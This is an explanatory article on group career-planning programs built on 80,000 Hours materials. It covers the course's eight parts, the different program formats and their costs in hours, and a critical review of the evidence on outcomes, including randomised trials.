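# Group career planning programs built on 80,000 Hours materials

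## What the programs are and which 80,000 Hours materials they use

Group career planning programs are short courses, usually four to six weeks long, in which small groups work through career advice from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Participants read part of the advice before each meeting, fill in a workbook, and discuss their answers with peers. They leave with a written career plan. Each group, called a cohort, starts together and follows one schedule. A facilitator, usually a peer rather than a careers professional, leads the discussions.

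The programs come from the effective altruism (EA) movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. University and city EA groups run cohorts, and a few organisations run them online. 80,000 Hours is part of the same movement. It says it grew from a student society in Oxford into an organisation with more than 50 staff that publishes research and advice on careers, runs a job board and gives free one-to-one advice. Its name refers to the number of hours in a typical career, based on working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

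EA groups also run introductory and in-depth programs, often called fellowships. Newcomers easily confuse these with planning cohorts because both have weekly readings, small groups and a facilitator, but fellowships are about EA ideas, and career planning is only one topic, often the last. In the six-week in-depth program that UChicago EA described in *What does EA mean for you?*, fellows also discuss what they morally value and how likely human extinction is this century. In EA Cambridge's *Reflections and Next Steps*, the final session of an in-depth program, career planning is one of five exercises and takes ten minutes. A planning cohort spends all its sessions on the plan, so some organisers expect people to have done the reading on EA ideas beforehand. *Career Planning Intensive*, a guide to running one such program, sets a threshold of more than 50 hours of thought about cause prioritisation,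 which means ranking the world's problems by how much good additional work on each would do.

### The eight parts of the planning course

Most of these programs draw on 80,000 Hours' planning course, which takes readers from long-term goals to next steps. The course consists of eight articles and a workbook. 80,000 Hours' *8-step career planning course* lists every prompt in the workbook and stars the most important ones. A couple of hours a week is ideal, according to 80,000 Hours' *Career planning series*. Suppose that Ruta, a second-year statistics student who half expects to become an actuary, joins a cohort.

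Part 1 is about goals. In *What does a fulfilling, high-impact career look like for you?*, 80,000 Hours separates positive impact from personal fulfilment and from other moral commitments, such as religious obligations. Impact here means, roughly, increasing wellbeing in the long term while treating everyone's interests as equal, whoever they are and whenever they live. Participants can write their own definition if they disagree. They then list three to six personal priorities and any other moral considerations. Ruta keeps the definition and writes that she wants colleagues she can learn from, regular hours and a job near her parents. The article also has a formula, on which much of the course rests:

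Expected impact = pressingness of the problem × effectiveness of the opportunity × personal fit

The formula is true by definition, since 80,000 Hours chose the terms so that they multiply. Pressingness is the value of a unit of resources spent on the problem in a typical way. Effectiveness is how much better a particular opportunity is than that typical use, multiplied by the resources it contributes. Fit is how much one person contributes compared with the average person in that line of work. The formula isn't evidence about any actual career, but it is a useful reminder that a job that scores very low on one factor will usually have little impact, even if it scores well on the other two.

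For Part 2, participants rank global problems. 80,000 Hours' *Which global problems do you think are most pressing?* recommends comparing them by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do, and neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to it. Tractability, or solvability, is how much progress extra effort would bring. In a separate note on its method, 80,000 Hours defined it as the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would solve, which is 10% or more where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

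A made-up case shows how the three combine. Two problems are equally important, and doubling the workforce on either would solve a tenth of it. If 100 people work on one and 10,000 on the other, a newcomer adds 1% to the first workforce and 0.01% to the second, and so does about 100 times as much good on the first. Nobody has figures this precise for real problems, so in a cohort the framework serves mainly as a checklist. 80,000 Hours nevertheless estimates that one person working on a top problem has, in expectation, the impact of over 100 people working on a more typical one. It calls this part in many ways the most important of the series.

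Participants can do their own research, rely on the views of people they trust, or do some of both, which is the recommended approach. They list two to five problems they think likely to be most pressing and three to ten they are less sure about, merge these into one ranking, and note their three to five biggest uncertainties. They don't consider personal fit at this stage. The workbook links to 80,000 Hours' own ranking as a possible starting point. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the most contentious thing about that ranking is its longtermism, the focus on improving the very long-term future. Ruta ranks pandemics first, then malaria, risks from advanced AI and factory farming. She isn't sure how much weight to give people who may live centuries from now, and her answer could move malaria to the top.

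Part 3 is by far the longest. Its subject is longer-term paths, meaning what someone might do over the next 5 to 25 years, beyond the immediate next step. A good path, in 80,000 Hours' *How to generate ideas for longer-term paths*, usually pairs a problem with a broad kind of role and stops short of a specific post. Participants look for paths in four ways:

- by asking what their top problems most need
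- by looking for work that builds transferable career capital
- by starting from their own strengths
- by asking what a community they belong to lacks

Career capital is anything that puts someone in a better position to have an impact later, such as skills, contacts, credentials, reputation or savings. Some of it, like experience managing people, is transferable, and some is useful mainly in one career path. 80,000 Hours thinks people give credentials too much weight and mentorship too little. It also warns that someone who spends years building career capital may lose interest in the problems they meant to work on. To guard against this, it suggests small steps, such as giving away 1% of income or keeping in touch with friends who share the aim.

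From the long list, participants pick three to six paths and write down what they are unsure of. They can score each path from 1 to 5 on impact, career capital, fit and personal priorities. 80,000 Hours warns that such scores hide tenfold differences, and suggests also imagining a plausible best and worst case for each path. Ruta's shortlist has epidemic modelling at a public health agency, statistical work on malaria trials, government statistics, and working as an actuary while making large donations (which EA calls earning to give).

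The short fourth part uses *Clarifying your strategic focus*, in which 80,000 Hours offers four ways to choose among next steps: bet on one longer-term path, explore several, take whatever builds the most career capital, or take whatever has the most impact now. Participants write down one and explain why they chose it. 80,000 Hours thinks students early in college should mostly explore. Ruta chooses to explore because she has never tried any of the work on her list. She will favour steps that teach her about her options over steps that merely look good on a CV.

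Part 5 covers the next step, which is a job, course or project lasting up to a few years. 80,000 Hours' *How to figure out your next career step* describes two ways to search for one, working backward by asking what would speed up progress on the longer-term paths and working forward from options already within reach. Participants make a long list, cut it to about five and rank their best guess first. That step, together with the longer-term paths it fits, is Plan A. Working backward, Ruta reads the biographies of epidemic modellers and decides she needs research experience. Working forward, she remembers that one of her lecturers takes summer students in a disease-modelling group in another city. Her Plan A is a summer there, with modelling or malaria trials as the longer-term aim.

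The next step is to plan for Plan A failing. Plan B is a promising alternative to switch to, and Plan Z is a fallback for when everything goes wrong. 80,000 Hours adapted the scheme from *The Start-up of You*, a career book by Reid Hoffman. *Planning to adapt* explains that an ambitious plan has a good chance of failing, and that people take risks more easily when they know they will be all right. Someone who can't tolerate their Plan Z should consider a safer Plan A. Ruta's Plan B is an internship in government statistics. For Plan Z, she would live with her parents and tutor schoolchildren in maths.

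By Part 7, participants have a draft plan. They copy the uncertainties from every earlier section into one list, show the plan to other people, and rank the uncertainties by how easily they could resolve each one and how much the answer would change the plan. 80,000 Hours' *How to investigate your career uncertainties and make a judgement call* lists ways to test a plan, starting with the quickest: an hour or two of reading, a conversation with someone in the field, about 20 hours of further conversations and books, a project of one to four weeks, and only then a commitment of 2 to 24 months. Participants should stop investigating when their best guess no longer changes, rather than when they feel confident, because some uncertainties will never go away.

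Someone in Ruta's cohort points out that the summer group, like most of the modelling jobs she has found, is far from her parents. Ruta had written "near my parents" in the first week and forgotten it. She also wonders whether agencies hire modellers without a doctorate, and puts that question at the top of her list because one phone call could settle it. After the call she fills in the workbook's closing statement, which covers her problems, her strategic focus and plans A, B and Z. She keeps Plan A for the summer only and sets a date in September to review it.

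In the last part, action, participants break the next step into small tasks and write down when they will do each. Ruta plans to email the lecturer by Friday, ask the department about summer funding the week after, and talk to her parents at Easter.

### Where the materials came from

80,000 Hours had people write plans in groups years before the course existed. In July 2013 it ran a one-day workshop for sixteen people in the Welsh countryside. 80,000 Hours' *Our first career workshop* reports that they wrote a full career plan at the start and another at the end, and that fourteen changed something in their plans. All of them came from a retreat for current and former staff and volunteers of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement. Because of this, and because they wrote the two plans only hours apart, the changes are weak evidence of what anyone did later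 in their career. Several participants said that writing the plan down had made a big difference.

80,000 Hours introduced Plans A, B and Z in *How to write a career plan* (2015). In 2017 it self-published a career guide and released an online planning tool that took between twenty minutes and an afternoon. In 2019 it shifted its emphasis to particular problems and career paths, and readers often concluded that everyone should go into AI safety, the technical work to prevent harm from advanced AI. Benjamin Todd, the organisation's founder, said this impression was wrong when he launched the current planning process in December 2020. In *A new, cause-general career planning process*, Todd (2020) hoped that the prompts would help people whatever problems they cared about, and that readers would judge a career by how carefully someone had planned it and acted on the plan. In May 2021 80,000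 Hours turned the long article into the weekly course and added a three-page summary.

Penguin published the career guide as a commercial book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, in May 2026. 80,000 Hours says the 2017 version reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped the new one would reach about 200,000 within two years. Todd lists three new chapters in *I'm publishing a book*: the skills that will be most valuable as AI advances, the most pressing AI risks, and how to make career decisions. 80,000 Hours still calls the book a cause-agnostic introduction, although the organisation decided in 2025 to focus on AI.

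A group starting now can choose between two sets of free online materials. One is the planning course, which 80,000 Hours was still offering as weekly emails in August 2026, and its long workbook. The other is the revised career guide, by then a 15-part series on 80,000 Hours' site, and the shorter *Career planning template*. The template suggests doing a first pass in one afternoon. It keeps the workbook's plans A, B and Z but drops much of the detail and makes some sections optional.

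The planning course is more thorough than the guide and better suited to people who already know the basic ideas, but it is older. Its article on longer-term paths refers readers to a 2019 survey for the biggest gaps in the EA community. Some section numbers in the articles no longer match the workbook, so a facilitator should check them before the first meeting. The guide is better for newcomers and for anyone worried about how AI will affect the job market. Organisers can also mix them. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA VP Career Planning Program Syllabus* combines readings from the course with exercises from the template.

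### Why do it in a group?

Anyone can read these materials alone for free, so organisers have to explain what a cohort adds. In *Applications open CEA career planning program 2024*, the Centre for Effective Altruism promised "structure, accountability, and feedback". According to its syllabus, a large part of the value comes from accountability, which is why the Centre encourages cohorts to fill in the template together every week.

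Scaling Altruism argues in *Taking steps towards having more impact*, its announcement of a six-week course for summer 2026, that good information is already available and the harder part is making time to read it and apply it to one's own situation. *Career Planning Intensive* adds that motivation is hard to find and that peers can offer both suggestions and criticism. 80,000 Hours wrote its course for people reading alone, but it tells them that a friend makes them "much more likely to finish", though it gives no figures.

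These claims all come from people who run or promote the programs. The claim about accountability is the most plausible, because a workbook this long is easy to abandon and weekly meetings give participants deadlines. The value of the feedback depends more on who is in the group. Another student can notice that Ruta has forgotten her own priorities, but probably can't tell her whether a public health agency would hire her.

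## How organisers choose a format and run the sessions

Organisers first have to decide whom to admit, since newcomers need more time and easier reading than people who already know EA. Scaling Altruism (2026) opened its course to anyone willing to put in six weeks, including people with no involvement in EA. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Applications Open* (2024) asked for a good understanding of core EA ideas or a completed introductory or in-depth program. EA Cambridge had similar expectations for its own career planning program, and gave the example of someone involved in EA for over a year.

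Organisers may want applicants to have some experience with cause prioritisation because ranking the world's problems is only one of the course's eight parts, and people who have never tried it could spend the whole program on it. *Career Planning Intensive* sets the threshold at 50 hours, but says that probably only "a fairly small fraction of EAs" have spent a lot of time on cause prioritisation. A university group that enforced this threshold might admit so few people that it had to cancel the program. Most student groups would probably do better to admit newcomers, use the career guide and add a session on global problems.

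### Group size and length

Cohorts are small. The Intensive takes three or four people, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA VP Career Planning Program* (2024) took four to eight. In a 90-minute meeting, each person gets about 22 minutes in a group of four and about 11 in a group of eight, which matters when everyone has a different plan to discuss. But small cohorts need more facilitators, and a cohort of three becomes a pair if one person is ill. The Centre tried to group people with similar career goals so that they had more shared context, though they may also share blind spots.

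Most programs last four to six weeks. Siddiqui and Wei organised one for students on the one-year Schwarzman Scholars course, whose careers office told them that six weeks would work much better than eight. Wei found that even six felt like a long commitment in a one-year course. The argument for a longer program is that answering some questions involves waiting. For example, a participant who emails a stranger on Monday to ask about the stranger's job may not have a reply by the next meeting.

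EA Cambridge dealt with this by holding five sessions in consecutive weeks and a sixth a month later, once participants had had time to try something. The Centre for Effective Altruism added a follow-up call four weeks after its last session. A late meeting takes little work to organise and gives the organiser a first chance to see whether anyone has acted on their plan.

### One course or separate tracks

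Participants in one cohort may be at very different stages. The Global Challenges Project, which then supported university EA groups, dealt with this by splitting the planning course into three tracks. Track 1 covers which problems to work on, Track 2 longer-term paths, and Track 3 next steps for the coming year. Each track meets for one hour a week for five weeks, so taking all three requires 15 weeks.

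The tracks rely more on research and presentations than on reading. At the first meeting, which is longer than the others, participants fill in the track's workbook side by side. The facilitator then comments on each workbook and holds a 15-minute one-to-one with each participant, who picks a topic to investigate. Participants choose a global problem in Global Challenges Project's *Exploring cause areas* and a longer-term path in *Exploring job paths Finding ways to make a difference*. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), which published its own copy of the format, says that every participant gives an informal 5 to 10 minute presentation on their findings at each of the other four meetings.

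Tracks let people skip what they have already done, and four presentations teach a participant more about four actual options than a general article would. But cohorts have to stay small, because six ten-minute presentations fill the hour and leave no time for questions. A group also needs enough participants to fill each track it runs, and someone who drops out after Track 1 will have formed an opinion about global problems but won't have made a career plan. A single course is better for a group with fewer than about ten applicants. A larger group can sort people by stage, as the organisers of the student program *EA Career Planning Intensive* did with the same three tracks.

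### Peers only or a mentor as well

Brown Effective Altruism, a student group, added mentors in January 2021. Each week, students completed two parts of the worksheet, received a mentor's comments on them, and discussed their plans in groups of three. After the last discussion, they had a one-hour call with the mentor. Brown Effective Altruism's *Career Workshopping Programs* describes a longer version in which the mentor stays with a student throughout and can introduce them to people in the fields they are considering.

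Participants in a student program in Chicago met their cohort for an hour a week to discuss the process of planning, and met alone with an organiser for another hour to discuss the content of their plans. These organisers were called mentors, but they were members of the student group's committee and didn't necessarily know about any particular career.

A mentor who knows the field can answer questions that peers can't, but few groups have one for every participant's interests. EA Blue's *Career Planning Club Weekly Guide*, written for a seven-week program in the Philippines in 2021, describes a less demanding arrangement. Organisers matched each participant with a professional on a similar career path for one call of about an hour in week five, and supplied an email template and questions to ask. The following week, participants told their cohort what they had learned and updated their plans.

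Groups can also send people to outside advisers. Career Advising Meta Forum's *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*, a list that career advisers compiled in 2025, says 80,000 Hours advises about 1,400 to 1,600 people a year, usually in a single call, and Probably Good, a nonprofit that advises on a wide range of causes, advises about 500. The Centre for Effective Altruism encouraged participants in its program to also apply for 80,000 Hours' advising. For most groups, advice from peers plus one conversation with an outside adviser is probably the best value.

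### The formats compared

The hours below are meetings plus whatever preparation the organisers ask for.

| Format | Prior knowledge of EA | Cohort | Schedule | Hours per participant | Mentor | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Career Planning Intensive* | Over 50 hours on cause prioritisation | 3–4 | 4 or 5 weekly meetings of 2 hours | 12–15, plus unfinished workbook sections | No | Guide available to adapt |
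| Global Challenges Project, three tracks | Not specified | Small group | 5 weekly meetings of 1 hour per track | 5 per track, plus research | No, but a short one-to-one with the facilitator | Materials available; the organisation has moved to other work |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, 2023 pilot | Expected | Small group | 5 weekly meetings of 1.5 hours | 12.5–15 | No | Ended |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024 rounds | Expected | 4–8 in the autumn round | 6 weekly meetings of 1.5 hours | 18 | No | Latest round ended in November 2024 |
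| Brown Effective Altruism, four weeks | Not specified | 3 | Weekly discussion and a final mentor call | 13, plus discussions | Yes | Ran in January 2021 |
| Brown Effective Altruism, longer version | Not specified | 3–4 | Three programs of 9 weeks each | At least 27 per program | Yes | Unclear |
| Chicago student program | Not required | Small group | Two 1-hour meetings a week | At least 3 a week | Yes | Unclear |
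| Scaling Altruism | Not required | Small group | 6 weekly meetings of 1.5 hours | 18–21 | No | Scheduled for June to August 2026; no later round known |

Several of these programs no longer run, but others can copy their materials. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran a pilot from September to October 2023 and two six-week rounds in 2024. Its *Career Planning Program* (2024) still lists the autumn 2024 round as the latest, and its *Courses on effective altruism* (2026) lists a bootcamp for career changers instead of a planning program. *Make your high-impact career pivot* describes the 2025 bootcamp, in which participants, most of them in mid-career, worked five to eight hours a day for four days. For people who wanted a longer cohort program, the Centre suggested the six-week Impact Accelerator from High Impact Professionals, a group for experienced workers.

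The Global Challenges Project has changed more. Its new parent organisation, Kairos, describes it as a series of three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* (2026) listed one in Oxford for June 2026. Applications for EA Cambridge's last advertised round closed on 21 January, probably in 2025.

High Impact Medicine (2025) built a course for doctors and medical students, partly from 80,000 Hours and Global Challenges Project materials, that was still recruiting in autumn 2026. *Hi Med Career Planning Course 2026* (High Impact Medicine, 2026) advertised another round for the week of 2 November, with competitive entry and 1.5 hours of meetings a week plus worksheets. A student group that wants a general program will probably have to run its own.

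### The Intensive, session by session

*Career Planning Intensive* is the most useful guide to copy because it has a timetable for every meeting. It recommends asking each participant, before the first meeting, for a page about their interests, strengths and current plans, so that the others can give informed feedback.

The first session covers fulfilment and impact. After introductions, participants talk one-to-one for 12 minutes each about questions such as what their life looked like three years ago. They then spend 45 minutes on what they mean by impact and what else they want from a job, and 10 minutes starting the workbook. Every session except the third ends with about 10 minutes for takeaways or next steps.

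The second session is the hardest, as the guide's author admits, because it combines global problems with longer-term paths:

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:10 | Greetings and an introduction to the session |
| 0:10–0:25 | Small groups discuss whose interests count morally, and problems that others may have missed |
| 0:25–0:40 | Small groups discuss which problems are most pressing and how to rank them |
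| 0:40–0:55 | Everyone fills in the workbook section on global problems |
| 0:55–1:00 | Break |
| 1:00–1:15 | Participants compare rankings, name their biggest uncertainties and think of roles that would help |
| 1:15–1:30 | Small groups discuss their strengths and career capital |
| 1:30–1:50 | Everyone fills in the workbook section on longer-term paths |
| 1:50–2:00 | Takeaways |

In the third session, participants choose a strategic focus and a next step, then make backup plans by asking why Plan A is most likely to fail. Afterwards they send the workbook to friends, mentors or supervisors for comments. The author suggests taking the next week off so that people have time to reply.

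In the fourth session, participants look for mistakes in their plans. They imagine that the plan has failed and explain what went wrong (a premortem). They also consider how they would feel about the decision after 10 minutes, 10 months and 10 years. They rank their uncertainties, write down what they will do in the next month and agree on a date for a follow-up call.

The timetable allows too little time for two sections. The workbook section on global problems gets 15 minutes, though the author expects it to take 30 to 40. The section on longer-term paths gets 20 minutes, and the author doubts that anyone will finish it in that time.

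For this reason the guide includes a five-week version, which splits the second session in two. Most of the extra two hours goes to discussion, including half an hour in which the group suggests paths for each participant in turn. This is a good use of a group, but it leaves little extra time to complete the workbook. Participants get 25 minutes to write the section on global problems, which is still too few, and the same 20 minutes as before for the section on longer-term paths.

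The calls leave too little time for writing throughout the program. The author says about half of each call is for the workbook, but the four timetables allow only 125 of 480 minutes for writing, or about a quarter. Brown Effective Altruism allowed about three hours for every two sections, or about 12 hours for all eight. Organisers should therefore tell applicants that most of the writing is homework. Starting each section together still helps, because people are more likely to finish something they have begun. The Global Challenges Project had participants fill in workbooks during the first session to commit them to doing it properly.

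### What the facilitator does

The Centre for Effective Altruism told participants to treat the facilitator as a sounding board who would offer guidance and check their reasoning. It didn't expect facilitators to have professional contacts in participants' fields, and it acknowledged that they received little training. It asked facilitators to do the weekly reading, lead the discussion, answer questions between sessions, and comment on the plans of participants who wanted feedback. It also advised them to do the exercises for their own careers so they would know where people get stuck.

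Much of a facilitator's job is asking questions. The Global Challenges Project advises facilitators to look for anything that confuses them in a participant's workbook and ask the participant to explain it. Suppose Ruta has written that epidemic modelling suits her. Even a facilitator who knows nothing about epidemics can ask what a modeller does in an ordinary week and how Ruta knows she would like it. If she can't answer, she has found something to investigate, and the facilitator can send her an interview with a modeller or suggest someone to talk to.

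Facilitators can also argue the other side when someone seems to have decided in advance, though the Global Challenges Project warns them not to push so hard that people feel they have to change their minds. They can give their own opinions if they are open about how little they know. Even so, a first-year student may take a casual remark from the person running the program as expert advice, so facilitators should be especially careful about telling anyone that they would or wouldn't succeed in a field.

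The administrative work matters just as much. In the first session, the facilitator explains that nobody will grade the workbooks or presentations, and asks participants not to dismiss a problem yet just because they can't see how they would contribute. Participants should book their one-to-one before they leave, because otherwise they forget. The facilitator provides the accountability that organisers advertise by opening the cohort's shared list of next steps each week and asking, for example, whether Ruta has emailed the lecturer.

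### Testing a plan in the Hot Seat

People can be too polite in ordinary discussion to find what is wrong with a plan. EA at UCLA's *Hot Seat Protocol*, a set of templates from 2025, sets aside sessions for criticism. Two to six people take turns in the "hot seat". Each gets a two-hour session in which the others criticise their plan (red teaming) and a later one in which the others help with it (blue teaming).

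Before the red team session, the person in the hot seat writes a memo about the problem they want to work on, how their work would help, their career capital, plans and uncertainties. They also choose a "hat", or point of view, for each critic. Ruta might pick three:

- the Evidence Checker, who asks what her confidence is based on
- the Fork Finder, who looks for alternatives she has missed
- the Boundary Setter, who looks out for overwork, since she wants regular hours

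The group then lists the skills that Plan A needs most. For each skill, Ruta estimates her current percentile among people who care about or work in the area, the percentile she could reach in one or two years, and the percentile she would need. For programming, she might estimate the 40th, 65th and 80th. A student can only guess at these numbers, but with a 15-point gap between what she could reach and what she would need, she would have reason to ask a working modeller how much programming the job takes.

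By the blue team session, she has revised the plan. The others now help her with practical tasks, such as rewriting her email to the lecturer, finding a programming course or thinking of people who could introduce her to modellers.

The Hot Seat exercise and the planning course use "Plan A" differently, which could confuse participants if organisers combine them. In the Hot Seat templates, it means the dream career if nearly everything goes right, rather than a best-guess next step. The exercise also needs a draft plan and some trust, so it fits better after a planning program than in place of one. The evidence for it is thin. EA at UCLA reports that many people in its pilot thought it was the most valuable thing the club had done, but they were members of the club that invented it.

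A group of four needs eight meetings, which take each participant 16 hours in total, including 12 on other people's plans. With six people, the total rises to 24 hours each. Three or four is therefore a sensible size, although a pair could finish in eight hours.

### What a program costs in hours

The Intensive takes about 20 hours of a facilitator's time, including preparation, for a cohort of three or four, or about 5 to 7 hours per participant. Twelve participants would take about 60 hours in cohorts of four, or 80 in cohorts of three. One student could hardly run all the cohorts alone in a term, so organisers would need to find several facilitators or offer fewer places.

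Larger cohorts reduce the time spent on meetings and preparation, but not the time spent commenting on workbooks, which depends on the number of participants. If an organiser splits the same 12 people into two cohorts of six, each with six 90-minute meetings, and each facilitator prepares for 90 minutes a week, meetings and preparation take 36 hours. Commenting on workbooks for 20 minutes per person per week adds 24 hours and brings the total to 60, the same as the less time-consuming version of the Intensive. An organiser who is short of time could instead comment on everyone's plan once, near the end, which would take four hours.

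Weekly mentoring takes the most time. The Chicago arrangement would require 12 hours of one-to-one meetings every week for 12 participants. Brown's four-week version needs only 12 hours of calls in total, plus time for written comments.

Participants' hours vary less between programs than the table suggests. The table's figure for the Intensive is 12 hours, the lowest of the complete courses, but finishing the worksheet adds about ten more if Brown's estimate is right. The total of about 22 is slightly more than Scaling Altruism's 18 to 21, which includes its workbook exercises. EA Cambridge asked for 2 to 3 hours of investigation a week on top of its six two-hour weekly sessions, or roughly 24 to 30 hours in all. A student who can spare only an hour or two a week would do better to fill in 80,000 Hours' short template and ask a friend to read the result.

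## What is known about the results

No one appears to have published a controlled study of a planning cohort that used 80,000 Hours materials. There are only a few reports by organisers on their own programs, covering roughly a hundred participants in total. Most only include results from the last meeting or soon after, before anyone has had time to change jobs.

### Who finished and what they reported

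The longest follow-up comes from the Agathon Career Fellowship, which graduate students at Harvard ran in autumn 2018. According to Holly Elmore, one of its three organisers, 44 people applied and 15 got places. The fellows met on four consecutive Mondays. They went through the 80,000 Hours career guide in the first three meetings, and in the fourth they coached each other in groups of three, spending 20 minutes on each person. Afterwards each fellow could have a half-hour conversation with an organiser.

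Seven fellows answered the exit survey. They rated the program highly and generally thought the best part was the company of others and the connections. Nine months later the organisers emailed everyone again, and five replied. One had realised they could finish their PhD without going on to an academic job, and was looking into other fields. Another had left financial regulation for a job applying behavioural science to government decisions, but had already been "strongly leaning" towards such a change. A third still had no idea what to do.

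At Schwarzman College, a one-year master's program in Beijing, most participants didn't finish the career planning program. Siddiqui and Wei report that about 25 students joined in spring 2022 and about 10 completed it. In autumn, about 20 signed up, 15 started and 6 completed it, so about 40% of those who started finished each time. In spring, the organisers had told people they could leave whenever the program stopped being useful, and Covid led many students to leave the college early. In autumn, Covid pushed the meetings online and interest fell sharply. Participants also struggled to fit the program around other college events.

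The organisers had tried to reduce the workload. Siddiqui had used 80,000 Hours' worksheet with newcomers in early 2022, but they struggled to follow it, so he wrote a shorter one. Participants had complained of repetition, especially between the parts on longer-term paths and strategic focus. Some had felt intimidated by the number of links on 80,000 Hours' site, so the new worksheet set specific reading for each of six weeks. The worksheet ended by helping people decide whether to explore more problems, investigate particular paths, plan the coming year or book a call with 80,000 Hours. Completion was no better in autumn than in spring, but Covid disrupted both terms, so this is poor evidence about the worksheet.

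Participants narrowed down the problems and career paths they were interested in. None switched completely from what they had been considering, though some said they might bring new topics into their work.

Dropout was also a problem after the Covid pandemic. EA Germany received about 50 applications for its summer 2024 round, and 23 people completed the program. In the next round, many participants left early or never attended. EA Germany then hired a course design expert, added more practical exercises and gave the program "one last chance" from August to October 2025. No results from that round seem to be public.

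The Centre for Effective Altruism doesn't seem to have published results for its 2023 pilot or its 2024 rounds. Its review of 2025 gives the number of people who completed its online courses, 769, up from 561 the year before, but not what they did next. A new staff member in charge of evaluation commented that measuring career changes was a top priority, but that he was still learning the job. The page for the Centre's bootcamp lists seven organisations where graduates work, but not the number of graduates or which of them already worked there before the bootcamp. Scaling Altruism has apparently published nothing yet about its summer 2026 course.

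### What missing answers do to the numbers

Five of the 15 Agathon fellows replied after nine months, and two of those five (40%) had changed their plans. The share among all 15 could be from 13%, if none of the other ten changed their plans, to 80%, if all of them did. It is probably nearer 13%, since fellows who changed their plans had more reason to reply, but there is too little data to be sure.

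In late 2022, three organisers ran four weekly workshops on careers in European policy for about 70 people. *What We've Learned from running an Impactful Policy Careers Workshop Series* (von Knebel, Jacobs and Wilke, 2023) reports that 27 participants answered a survey afterwards, and 14 of them had changed their short-term career plans. That is about half of those who answered, but the share of all participants could be anywhere from 20% to 81%. More participants wouldn't have narrowed this range much, because it comes from the missing survey answers. Sixteen respondents also said the workshops had changed their long-term plans or how they thought about them.

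The width of this range is the share of people who didn't answer. It was 67 percentage points for Agathon, where five more replies would have halved it, and 61 for the policy workshops, although the workshops had more than four times as many participants.

Surveying only the people at the last meeting makes the problem worse because it leaves out dropouts. At Schwarzman in autumn, such a survey would have missed at least nine of the 15 people who started, and those nine probably had the lowest opinion of the program. The policy workshop organisers acknowledge that most of their respondents had attended all four sessions.

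### What counts as a result

Suppose Ruta rates her program 9 out of 10, finishes the workbook and writes that she now prefers epidemic modelling to actuarial work. The next summer she joins the disease-modelling group. Organisers could report her satisfaction, her finished plan, her changed intention or her new job, and each measures something different. They would also need to know whether she would have joined without the program. She might well have, because her lecturer takes students every summer.

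Satisfaction is the easiest result to measure and is almost always high. EA Philippines held a three-day career planning retreat in 2023 for 38 people, including speakers and organisers. Participants' average rating for how likely they were to recommend it was 9.3 out of 10. More than half said they had made at least five new connections, defined as people they would feel comfortable asking for a favour. Counting connections is more useful than asking for a rating, because contacts can lead to jobs. A weekend together may also be better for making contacts than six weekly calls. But the retreat's career results were mostly plans for the next one to three months, such as applying for a master's degree or looking for an internship.

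All 11 participants in High Impact Medicine's 2023 pilot completed a career plan, which at least shows that they did the work, and ten answered the feedback survey. This is a much better record than Agathon's. When a reader asked how participants' careers had changed, High Impact Medicine replied that it would study later cohorts more thoroughly and had started work on a paper.

The *German EA Intro Program Report Summer 2023 and before* reports that 92.5% of respondents planned some career-related activity. Among the most common were having a one-to-one conversation and making a copy of 80,000 Hours' planning template. Someone can do both in a week and never change jobs, so the figure can sound more impressive than it is.

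There are a few examples of people who did change jobs. Henning Peters took EA Germany's program, then applied to a charity incubator he hadn't known about and co-founded a charity. Organisers choose their best stories, so these examples don't show how often this happens. Counting only job changes would also miss other useful outcomes. Paul Wochner, another participant in the German program, decided to stay in consulting and donate to animal welfare. That could be the right decision, and he said he felt clearer about his path.

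Hardly anyone estimates what would have happened without the program. One exception is Brian Tan, who helped organise the Philippine retreat and started planning an AI safety project there with two other people. He thought there was about a 30% chance that they wouldn't have worked on it together that year without the retreat. He also thought the retreat had probably sped up their plans by one or two months. These estimates are guesses by someone with an interest in the answer, but they are much more informative than saying the retreat "led to" the project.

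In February 2020, the Local Career Advice Network asked 27 organisers of EA groups in 15 countries about their career activities for its *Exploratory Careers Landscape Survey 2020*. Many hadn't followed up with participants, so they were unsure whether they had changed anyone's plans. They rated one-to-one conversations as the most useful activity, though most often only "moderately useful". Workshops and other events drew the most people but were most often rated "somewhat useful". The sample was small, a third of it came from national groups, and the ratings were organisers' opinions rather than measured results.

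Having outsiders ask the questions can make the answers more trustworthy. Herbert and mariekedev (2026), in *EA Netherlands*, describe 24 interviews that their national group commissioned from a research firm. The interviewers didn't know which program they were evaluating and didn't prompt people about it, so participants had less reason to be polite. Eighteen of the 24 linked a concrete change in their career or education to the group. This is stronger evidence than an exit survey, but it covers several years of courses, events and a shared office, and there was no comparison group. The evaluation was part of a €20,000 budget, far more than a student group could spend.

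### Controlled studies of similar programs

The closest thing to a proper test is a pair of randomised trials run by Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work that benefits animals. One trial tested a roughly nine-week online course, and the other tested a single advising call of about an hour. The course taught ideas about EA, animal advocacy and career strategy, and ended with help writing a career plan, either in a group workshop or through 80,000 Hours' materials. It had a lot in common with a planning cohort, though it was less interactive and spent more time on ideas.

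For the course, the organisation randomly chose 161 of 321 applicants to take part and told the rest that it couldn't offer them a place. For the calls, it chose 68 of 134. Six months after people applied, it asked both groups about their attitudes, career plans, actions and expected impact. Only 42 of the 161 people invited to the course finished all of it, while 62 of the 68 offered a call had one.

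The clearest difference for the course was in career plans. Compared with the control group, about two more people in ten reported small changes to their long-term plans, or one more in ten reported substantial changes. Calls seemed to affect actions more. Among people who had calls, about one more in ten had found a new role they thought would help them do more for animals. Neither service had much effect on attitudes.

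These differences may not be real. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, it found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. In addition, fewer people in the control groups answered the second survey. If those who got little from the course or call were also less likely to answer, the results would overstate the benefits. One adviser on the study thought the organisation should have been more tentative about whether the services had any effect.

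Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, and thought those results were promising too. This method avoids missing survey answers, but that is a short time to change careers, and somebody has to judge which jobs count as better.

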